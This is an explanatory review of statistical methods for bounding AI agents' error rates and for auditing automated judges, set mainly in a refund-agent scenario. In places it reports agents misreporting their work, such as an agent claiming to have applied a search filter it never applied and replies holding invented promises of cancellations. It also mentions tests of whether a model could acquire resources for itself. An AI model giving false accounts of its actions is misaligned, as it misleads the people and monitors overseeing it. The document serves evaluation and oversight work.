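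All of these results rely on agents' self-reports. A review on PREreview, an open peer review site, objects that such reports are often poorly calibrated and change with the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues reply that most users of leading models have no practical alternative, because developers do not give them access to the model's internal signals, and using a second model to judge each trajectory adds cost and delay. Self-reports are worth testing because deployers will be tempted to use them, but a poor score does not show that an agent's errors cannot be detected in other ways.

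### Whether higher accuracy makes these tests unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept a sceptic's possible argument that reliability will take care of itself as models become more capable, but only for a perfect agent, which never fails and so is perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time.

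The sceptic has a stronger case on outcome consistency than this reply suggests. When average accuracy a is above one half, the score cannot fall below (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. This fits the tracker's results, where the four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. The pattern does not hold among less accurate agents. The least accurate, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 because it fails so regularly, while one at 50.3% scores 0.55.

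A high consistency score at 99% accuracy would still not solve the deployer's problem. An agent that fails at random on 1% of a million refunds makes 10,000 errors. Its consistency score of 0.96 is high only because errors are rare, and the deployer cannot use it to tell which refunds the agent got wrong.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly using CORE-Bench, in which an agent runs the code behind a scientific paper and reports a result. The best agent passes all 39 tasks, and the next four pass 97.4%. The researchers ran five OpenAI models five more times each and asked the models how confident they were. More accurate agents were also more consistent, as the sceptic would predict. But although the agents passed 93% of their runs, their stated confidence averaged only 32%, and none could tell its successes from its failures better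 than chance. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, even though failed commands were unrelated to whether the final answer was right.

With only about 14 failures per agent, the discrimination result is imprecise, but the gap of about 61 points between confidence and success is too large to be explained by sampling error. On this evidence, greater accuracy makes an agent's results more consistent, at least in a small sample, but does not make the agent better at judging when to ask for help.

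Reliability may still improve quickly. If the trend in Rabanser and colleagues' first results continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years, but the researchers do not expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. In the newest results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were slightly more reliable than their predecessors on τ-bench but no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker still covered only 15 agents in late November 2026, and it did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

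### When consistency is not wanted

Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool is of little use if it produces the same ideas every time, and an agent that can try several routes may get around an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let deployers reweight or omit any metric.

A refund agent should reach the same outcome for any two customers with identical claims. The steps it takes can vary, provided it checks identity before it pays. The sequence metric is too blunt to enforce this because it penalises harmless changes of order as much as dangerous ones. A separate check for each required order of steps would work better.

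High outcome consistency is not evidence of safety either, because an agent can make the same mistake every time. If it overpays every foreign-currency refund, the error affects every customer who requests one until someone notices.

### How far the results apply to other agents

The Princeton study covers two benchmarks, and results on one only weakly predict results on the other. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives overall consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84, and the lower score is evidently for GAIA. Fixing the temperature at zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy. The doubts about using a language model as a judge apply only to the study's two safety metrics, because both benchmarks check success without one.

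The overall reliability score needs particular care. Within consistency, for instance, it weights the steadiness of costs as heavily as the steadiness of results, but a bank and a research group would want different weights, as the PREreview review points out. A deployer would do better to look at the individual metrics that matter for its own use.

The most serious limitation is that the researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. Scaffolds can affect results as much as models do. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 passed 94.9% of CORE-Bench tasks with OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold and 51.3% with CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but its results differed between them on 12 of the 39 tasks.

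Updates to a scaffold can have a similar effect. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one, which stopped after far fewer steps. A deployer therefore has to test the model and scaffold together, in the versions its customers will use, and retest when either changes.

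## Putting an upper bound on the error rate

Suppose a retailer tests its refund agent on ten refunds and finds no errors. An agent that gets one refund in ten wrong would still pass this test about 35% of the time. The retailer therefore needs an error bound, the highest error rate that the observations cannot rule out at a stated confidence.

### The bound after a clean test

If an agent makes an error on a share e of its tasks, and the tasks are independent of one another, the chance of n tasks in a row without an error is (1 − e)^n. The 95% bound is the value of e at which this chance falls to 5%:

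(1 − e)^n = 0.05

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes ten runs without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 25.9%. An agent with a higher error rate would have less than a one in twenty chance of completing all ten without an error.

For larger tests there is a shortcut, the rule of three. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

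e ≈ 3/n

Drug researchers use this rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. If none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
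| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

The last row shows aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure, measured in flight hours instead of runs. A retailer that tolerates each of four kinds of serious refund error at most once per 400,000 refunds would need about 1.2 million refunds with none of these errors. At 1,000 refunds a day, that would take more than three years.

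Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use the calculation to criticise a common rule that lets an agent act unattended after ten clean approvals. (Their company sells software that controls what agents may do.) The objection is that ten runs cannot distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. They also warn that the 25.9% upper bound is not the chance that the next action fails. If every error rate from 0 to 100% had been equally likely beforehand, the chance of an error on the eleventh run would be one in twelve, or 8.3%.

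### When the test turns up errors

If k of n runs contain an error, the bound is the value of e at which k or fewer errors would have only a 5% chance:

sum over j from 0 to k of (n choose j) × e^j × (1 − e)^(n − j) = 0.05

Statisticians call this the exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, bound. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) prefer it to the usual "estimate plus or minus a margin" because that approximation is unreliable when the error rate is near zero. If a test finds no errors, the approximation gives zero plus or minus zero, however small the test was.

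One error raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A deployer that wants a 0.5% bound but is willing to accept an error or two must therefore run a longer test:

| Errors allowed | Bound | Runs needed for a 0.5% bound | Chance that an agent with a 0.1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3.0/n | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | about 4.7/n | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | about 6.3/n | 1,258 | 87% |

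The right-hand column gives a reason to run the longer test. An agent with one-fifth of the allowed error rate would still fail the 598-run test almost half the time. The deployer has to fix the number of runs and allowed errors in advance, because extending a test whenever it fails gives a bad agent extra chances to pass. Checking results as they arrive requires a confidence interval designed to stay valid under repeated checking.

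After a deployer repairs the fault behind an error, the cautious course is to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), citing work by Littlewood and Wright from 1997, warns against starting the count again from zero.

Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so setting several bounds raises the chance that at least one is too low. Taneja and Weber calculate that if an agent earns unattended access to 100 areas of work through 100 separate tests, about five of those permissions could be mistakes. The retailer with four kinds of grave error can keep the overall chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% equally among the four bounds. Each bound then has up to a 1.25% chance of being too low, and the number of clean refunds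 needed for a 0.5% bound rises from 598 to 875.

### From one action to a whole period

A 0.5% error rate per action sounds low, but 1,000 actions at that rate bring five expected errors. The chance of at least one error in T actions is

1 − (1 − e)^T

which is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%. Taneja and Weber therefore advise an organisation to decide how many failures it can accept in a quarter and derive the size of the test from that.

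Suppose the retailer wants a 95% chance of no grave error in its next T refunds. It needs an error rate low enough that (1 − e)^T = 0.95. Combining this with the formula for a clean test gives

n = T × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58T

The clean test has to be 58 times as long as the period it covers. Even if the retailer accepts a 50% chance of no grave error, the test has to be more than four times as long.

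*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same formula to the steps within one trajectory. To estimate expected harm, it multiplies the result by the severity of a harmful action and by its blast radius, meaning how much money or data the action can reach. When the risk per step is small, doubling the number of steps between reviews slightly less than doubles the risk under this formula, although the paper states that it more than doubles. At a 0.1% risk per step, the risk is 4.9% over 50 steps and 9.5% over 100.

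### Repeated tasks and the effective sample

The calculation assumes that each run is a separate piece of evidence. Running the same task 40 times breaks this assumption, because an agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again. If a test has n runs, with m runs of each task, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same task, then

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

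With no correlation, the effective sample is n. With perfect correlation it is n/m, the number of different tasks.

*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation in seven collections of agent trajectories. The last two columns below show what the 95% bound would be if every run in four of those collections had been error-free.

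| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Correlation | Effective sample | Bound from all runs | Bound from effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use dialogues | 1,280 | 84 | 0.25 | 257 | 0.23% | 1.2% |
| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 0.43 | 30 | 0.57% | 9.5% |
| Simple web tasks | 512 | 32 | 0.80 | 39 | 0.58% | 7.4% |
| Code repair | 899 | 382 | 0.64 | 459 | 0.33% | 0.65% |

The 520 terminal sessions provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones because they cover just 13 tasks. Code repair's effective sample size shrinks much less, despite its higher correlation, because it has 382 tasks. These correlations are for ordinary success and failure, and rare errors might be more or less concentrated in particular tasks. A test with no errors can't show which, because it has no variation from which to estimate the correlation. The safest approach is to count each task once.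 An agent that never broke a constraint in five runs of each of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks would then have an upper bound of 10.9% on its error rate, compared with 2.3% if all 130 runs were counted as independent.

Gan and colleagues also tested what happens when the clustering is ignored, by using the exact binomial bound to decide which of an automated judge's verdicts needed no human check. On the simple web tasks, the error rate exceeded its limit in 17.5% of the samples they redrew from the data, although the bound is meant to keep that figure to 5%. The bound held on less clustered collections and in three simulations designed to make it fail, so only one collection provides evidence that it fails in practice. They propose resampling whole tasks to see how much the error rate varies, but this does not help when a test finds no errors, because every resample will also contain none.

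### Different customers and a changed agent

A bound applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. With the earlier mix of one foreign-currency refund in fifty, a test of 598 refunds includes only 12 in foreign currencies. Even if the agent handles all 12 correctly, its error rate on such refunds could still be as high as 22%. If they make up one in five of the retailer's actual refunds and account for all the errors, the overall error rate could be 4.4%, about nine times the 0.5% bound from the test. The retailer could fix this by drawing test cases at random from its own past refunds or by testing many more foreign-currency refunds. A bound also applies only to the conditions of the test, so a clean record from a period when staff approved every refund bounds only the error rate with human review.

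Changes other than a new model or scaffold also call for a retest. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts the deployer's instructions, the decoding settings, the documents the model can search, and any filters, caching or routing between models as part of the assessed system. A change to any of these can invalidate the evidence, and three years of refunds would probably span many such changes.

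According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), testers can often keep their task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts of the system after an update, but they need new evidence for claims about the model's outputs if the model has materially changed. For self-driving cars, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a cautious method for applying an existing driving record to new surroundings. The old record raises confidence, though with diminishing gains, and the method depends on a prior belief that the car is no less safe in the new setting. The method does not yet cover changes to the car's software.

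Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, studied how much a deployer can learn from old trajectories before changing an agent. Their main example is adding a safety gate, software that scores the risk of each action and blocks those above a limit. The deployer replays the old trajectories through the gate. If the gate blocks nothing, the old result stands. If the gate would have ended the task, the deployer can count the harm done up to that point, provided the log shows when the harm happened. But if the gate blocks an action and lets the agent try something else, the old trajectories don't show what the agent would do next.

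The researchers could not tell from 7,200 logged trajectories of command-line work whether either of two such gates was acceptable. They then restored the saved state at each blocked action and reran only those cases, which led to the same decisions as a live test with half as many calls to the agent. Old results apply to a new model only where it takes the same actions as its predecessor. The method also assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent does not behave differently because it has learned of the change.

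### Harms that take several steps

When a harm requires several steps, the risk depends on what remains in place after a failed attempt. Suppose an impostor wants a refund agent to send money to a stranger. The agent would have to accept a false identity, change the email address on the account, add a new bank account and issue the refund. The retailer tests each of these four steps ten times, with the earlier steps already completed, and the agent refuses all 40 times.

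Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what such a record can establish. They consider tests of whether a model could carry out a dangerous project, such as acquiring resources for itself, so a "success" by the agent is the harmful event. For four milestones with ten failed attempts at each, they work out, at 97.5% confidence, how many further attempts the agent could make before the chance of completing all four might exceed 1%.

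| Effect of a failed attempt | Attempts covered by the 1% bound |
|---|---|
| The agent goes back to the beginning | 169 |
| The agent keeps all its progress | 10 |

A computer-assisted proof raises the first figure to 185.

The difference comes from the number of ways the agent can succeed. In the worst case consistent with the 40 failures, each step has a success rate p of 8.8%, found by solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.025. If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. Such a run can start at 166 points in 169 attempts, each with a probability of 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000. These probabilities add up to just under 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, and even ten attempts contain 210 possible sets of four.

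For B attempts at a task with k steps, when p is very small, the chance of completing the task is approximately

B × p^k if every failure erases progress

(B × p)^k / k! if the agent keeps its progress

With four steps, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk if failures erase progress, but multiplies it by 16 if they do not. To keep the risk over a million attempts below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 1,200 clean results in the first case and about 16 million in the second. A retailer can make failures erase progress by undoing any account changes and starting a new session whenever the agent refuses a step. The impostor then has to get through all four steps without a refusal.

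The calculation assumes that the success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as the rates in real use, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. The audit cannot test this assumption, which could be false if an agent learns from its failures, reaches a state that makes the next step easier than the tester's version did, or finds a route that skips a step.

A shared cause can also make the assumption false. Suppose a flaw is present in 1% of conversations and makes the agent accept every request. Tests of each step in fresh conversations would find a 1% success rate, and multiplying the rates for two steps would give one in 10,000. The real risk is one in 100, because both steps succeed whenever the flaw is present. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete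 whole tasks. The retailer could partly check its estimate by running some attempts from beginning to end.

### Estimating errors too rare to observe

When a deployer cannot carry out 300,000 clean runs, it can test the agent under conditions that make errors more likely. GS and colleagues add increasing amounts of noise to what an agent observes and to the actions it takes, and calculate a separate bound at each level. These bounds show the conditions in which the agent meets the required error rate. They tried this on simulated control tasks, but a retailer could do something similar with failing payment tools and misleading customer messages.

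A stress test bounds the error rate in normal use only if the deployer knows how much more common the test makes errors. If the harsh conditions make an error 100 times as common, 3,000 clean runs rule out error rates above about one in 1,000 under stress and one in 100,000 in normal use. But measuring that factor of 100 requires observing enough errors in both settings, and the stress test was needed because errors in normal use are rare. Without the factor, passing the test is encouraging but doesn't bound the rate in normal use. Deliberately searching for failures has a similar limitation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use and still miss others that will occur.

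Importance sampling solves the problem of the unknown factor when the tester can see the model's probabilities. The tester alters the model so that it produces the harmful output more often, draws samples from the altered version, and gives each harmful sample a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an error. Harmless answers count as zero. The average over all samples estimates the original model's error rate.

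*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when it answered each once. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling let the researchers estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it generally required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

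Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in the tests where they could best verify the answer. The estimates were still rough. On the smaller of their two models, 95% of repeated estimates for such events fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

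Neither method is ready for a typical deployer. Both require access to the model's internals, which a retailer renting a commercial model does not have. They also estimate the risk for one fixed request at a time, and Yang and colleagues' largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters. In long trajectories, the weights multiply at every step, so a few samples can dominate the estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses another technique, which approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It also proposes a scoring rule that can penalize underestimates more than overestimates. This suits safety work, where the most likely mistake is to report a risk of zero.

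Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small set of test requests to a much larger deployment. For each test request, they measure the probability p that the model misbehaves, even when p is small, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line. They then extend the line to predict how likely the model is to misbehave on the worst request in the larger deployment. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

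Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this depends on two assumptions. The line must stay straight beyond the test data, and the test must include the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. On real user messages marked as toxic, the forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tried. Their remedy is to train the model itself until the forecasts become accurate. In two artificial settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a grid with hidden traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A deployer could use such forecasts to decide where to test more, but they are not error bounds, because they come with no stated confidence that the true risk is below the forecast. Forecasts from production traffic are at least based on requests that customers really make.

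### Limiting the loss instead of the error rate

A deployer can also reduce the harm each error can do, which is often easier than proving errors are rare. After 598 clean refunds, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.5%. If the payment tool allows refunds of up to $2,000, the average loss could be as high as $10 per refund. Lowering the limit to $50 reduces that to 25 cents. The retailer would need about 24,000 clean refunds to reach 25 cents with the $2,000 limit.

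*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) describes how conformal risk control, a statistical method, can limit the average of any loss with a known maximum, such as excess cost in dollars. The retailer might use it to choose the refund size above which a member of staff takes over. After n clean test cases, the method guarantees an average loss of no more than the maximum loss divided by n + 1, or $3.34 for 598 refunds with a $2,000 limit. This is lower than the earlier $10 bound because it holds on average over all the tests the retailer might have run, rather than with 95% confidence. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to the average of the worst losses, such as the worst 5%. Both versions need test cases that resemble real ones, and losses that never rise as the rule becomes stricter.

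A limit on total losses does not depend on the error rate. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), each agent has a budget for the damage it could do, and software deducts from the budget before every action. An agent that passes work to another agent cannot give that agent a larger budget than its own. A retailer that allows its agent to send $500 a day to accounts not on file can lose at most $182,500 a year that way, even if every such payment is wrong. The deployer has to decide in advance how much to deduct for each action, though, and this is much harder for disclosing a customer's address than for making a payment.

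The limit also has to work. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which proposes spending limits for agents, reports that its own software had an enforcement defect that nobody could have detected from outside, because everything an operator could inspect was correct. The researchers found it only after they had proved their results. They recommend asking which test would fail if the enforcement code were deleted. A retailer can switch off the payment limit in a test environment and check that its tests report a failure.

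## Correcting for mistakes by the automated judge

An error bound assumes that someone recognises every error in the test. One employee would take about 21 working weeks to read 10,000 refund trajectories at five minutes each, so many deployers use an automated judge. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 52% of survey respondents used one and 74% had people check the agent's outputs.

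A judge can miss real errors and flag cases that contain none. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of error-free cases it passes. Misses lower the measured error rate, and false alarms raise it. Misses also make a test with no flagged errors weaker evidence that the error rate is low. Suppose a judge with no false alarms flags none of 598 refunds. If it catches every error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.5%. If its sensitivity is 0.2, the bound rises to 2.5%, because it catches only a fifth of errors.

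### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Suppose a refund agent gets 2% of 10,000 refunds wrong, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95.

| | Wrong refunds | Correct refunds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 6.5% of refunds, more than three times the true error rate. Three-quarters of its flags are false alarms, because correct refunds outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

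If e is the true error rate, then

flagged rate = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain e gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + e × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for e gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which its two inventors published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

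For the refund agent this is 0.015/0.75, or 2%. The denominator is the judge's chance of flagging a wrong refund minus its chance of flagging a correct one. It is zero for a judge that flags at random. When it is close to zero, small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the answer.

The result can depend heavily on specificity. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be anything from zero to a half:

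| Specificity | True error rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 47% |
| 0.95 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.90, false alarms alone would account for all the flags.

A deployer has to estimate both figures from cases that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for it. They define sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. In terms of errors, with f for the flagged rate, n judged cases, and a labelled set of m_e errors and m_c error-free cases, the variance is approximately

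[f(1 − f)/n + e² × sens(1 − sens)/m_e + (1 − e)² × spec(1 − spec)/m_c] / (sens + spec − 1)²

With 100 labelled cases of each kind, the estimate for the refund agent is 2% plus or minus 5.6 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be useful. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity term. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 5,800 labelled correct refunds. Staff could get the same precision without a judge by reviewing about 750 refunds chosen at random.

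Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge with human labels gives a more precise estimate than using the same labels to estimate the agent's error rate directly. For an error rate of 2%, their condition requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 98% if the two are equal, so the judge has to make mistakes about as rarely as the agent does. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

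### What judges detect and miss

A judge's sensitivity depends on what it sees and what it is instructed to check. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *trajectory-judge* on a simulated refund desk. A script handled 100 cases correctly, and software then made 300 faulty versions, each with a single fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The judges were small models that run on one workstation.

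| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% |
| Same model, checks every step | 86% | 0% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, checks every step | 99% | 100% |

The smallest model looks best in the first column alone because it flagged nearly everything. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge that saw only the reply flagged those faulty runs exactly as often as the correct runs they came from. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the difference between the flag rates for faulty and correct runs in matched pairs.

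Checking every step exposed all the faults of those four kinds. But the same judge caught only 9 of 50 invented promises in the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. It raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases were faulty, nearly half of its flags would be false.

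Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. When a language model ran the refund desk itself, automatic checks found 13 faulty runs out of 60, and the step-checking judge flagged only six of those 13. That is a sensitivity of 46%, compared with 86% for planted faults, though the sample is small.

Judges of web agents have had similar problems. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues had experts label 1,302 trajectories and compared the labels with the verdicts of 12 judges. For every judge, at least 30% of the trajectories it marked as successful were failures. One judge, GPT-4o mini, found 71% of the trajectories with potentially harmful side effects, but only 7% of the trajectories it flagged for side effects had them. Judges also tended to accept the agent's account of what it had done. One agent wrote that it had applied a search filter when it had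 not, and the judge repeated the claim. The judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) still found substantial noise when leading models checked detailed rubrics for research and coding tasks.

### A release gate that ignored its judge

Detecting an error is useful only if the detection leads to action. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, including for a Singapore coffee brand. A judge scored each test conversation, and a separate release gate decided whether it passed. In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring error patterns that human reviewers found. In another batch, of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects that reviewers confirmed.

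The judge had often described the faults. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes were about the contents of the cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But the judge's rubric had only three categories: the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation. The judge filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed check, so the 125 notes had no effect.

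Half of the 30 error patterns that reviewers eventually confirmed belonged to categories missing from the rubric, such as safety and keeping track of the order. Many involved several turns of the conversation. In one scenario, a customer with items in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that scores only the tone of the last reply would miss the dangerous order.

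The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot recover the true error rate from the 100-conversation result. When the flagged rate is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true error rate. Zhang and colleagues use a 10% flagged rate and a sensitivity of 0.2 to illustrate how large an undercount could be, not to estimate how often their agent fails. They calculated sensitivity by counting error patterns instead of conversations, and they did not measure specificity.

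Zhang, Wang and Lei studied their own company's product, but their findings are unflattering and so unlikely to be marketing. However, the 23 defects came from one analyst's review, and the test conversations overrepresented difficult requests. The 2 of 9 result is also compatible with a true catch rate from 6% to 55%. The evidence about the missing categories and the unused scores is stronger because it comes directly from the system's logs and code.

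A retailer could avoid this failure by giving its judge one category for each constraint in its written definition of errors, and having the gate fail any conversation with a serious violation. It should then plant a known error of each kind and confirm that the gate fails those conversations. Zhang and colleagues propose similar repairs but have not tested how many more errors these repairs would catch.

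### Why a correction for one agent can mislead for another

Measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them for every agent would save a lot of human labelling. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if errors become more or less common, as long as the judge is equally good at recognising them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) explains why that condition often fails. A judge may be less accurate on long trajectories or certain kinds of task, and these may be more common with a new agent.

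They derive the resulting bias for success rates. For error rates, the corrected estimate differs from the truth by

bias = [e × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − e) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

Suppose the retailer replaces its refund agent with one that has the same 2% error rate but takes more steps. If the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the correction still uses the old values, the corrected estimate drops to 0.9%. If its specificity falls instead, from 0.95 to 0.93, the estimate rises to 4.6%. When errors are rare, a small change in specificity matters more than a large change in sensitivity because specificity applies to the cases without errors, which are nearly all of them.

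Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of the *AgentRewardBench* data. In that analysis, three judges correctly passed 84% to 88% of successful trajectories in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Correcting each agent's success rate with figures from the other agents gave estimates that ranged from 18.6 points too low to 9.7 points too high.

Their own results come from simulations, some of them partly based on real data. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, they applied one correction to all four, using the true values of the judge's average sensitivity and specificity. The largest bias was 24.5 points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time. In 250 repetitions, the corrected success rates never put all four agents in the right order. Measuring the two averages more accurately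 could not have helped, since the true values were already used.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data, though on exam questions rather than agents. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The raw scores were also wrong, but by less, putting Gemma 13 points behind. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09 (chance is 1). Correcting each model separately removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

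A deployer could try to measure the judge's accuracy separately for each type of trajectory. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 types, defined by length, task and tool use. Even with 4,800 human labels, about a fifth of the new agent's trajectories belonged to types with too few labels to measure the judge's accuracy, and the corrected estimates were off by an average of 7.7 points.

Adding judges does not reliably help either. Mohammadi's step-checking judge did no better with three votes, because it usually made the same mistake each time. In theory, one can estimate the error rates of three different judges without human labels, but only if their mistakes are independent. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues found that this method's average error rose from 0.85 to 3.4 points as the judges' mistakes became more alike.

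### Random human audits

A more dependable approach is to have people review a random sample of the new agent's own trajectories. The judge's scores then make the estimate more precise, but its mistakes do not bias it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The judge scores every trajectory.
2. The deployer sets the probability that a person will review each trajectory. This can depend on the judge's score but must never be zero.
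3. A random draw with those probabilities selects the trajectories, and staff decide whether each one contains an error.
4. The deployer combines the judge's scores with the staff's decisions.

For each trajectory, let m be the error probability predicted from the judge's score, φ the probability of review, and R equal to 1 if staff reviewed it and 0 if not. If they did, y is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

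error rate = average of [m + (R/φ) × (y − m)]

A trajectory with a one in ten chance of review represents ten like it, so its correction counts ten times. On average, R/φ equals 1, so m cancels and y remains. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate, as long as nobody uses a trajectory's own human label to set its m.

In the refund example, staff might review all 650 flagged refunds and a random tenth (935) of the 9,350 others. Here m is 1 for flagged refunds and 0 for the rest. Staff confirm 160 errors among the flagged refunds and find, say, four among the others. Each of those four represents ten errors, so the estimated error rate is (160 + 40)/10,000, or 2%. The margin is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if staff had reviewed the same number of refunds at random without a judge.

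Most of that gain comes from using the judge to choose which cases people review. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates the benefit when every case has the same chance of review. A large set of judge scores can then reduce the number of human reviews needed by at most a share ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. With a ρ² of 0.7, 65 human reviews plus 2,000 judge scores give as precise an estimate as 200 human reviews alone. But the refund judge has a ρ² of only about 0.18, despite its sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.95, because few of its flags are true errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests not using a judge when ρ² is below 0.2. That advice is too strict for a deployer who can review a larger share of flagged cases than of unflagged ones.

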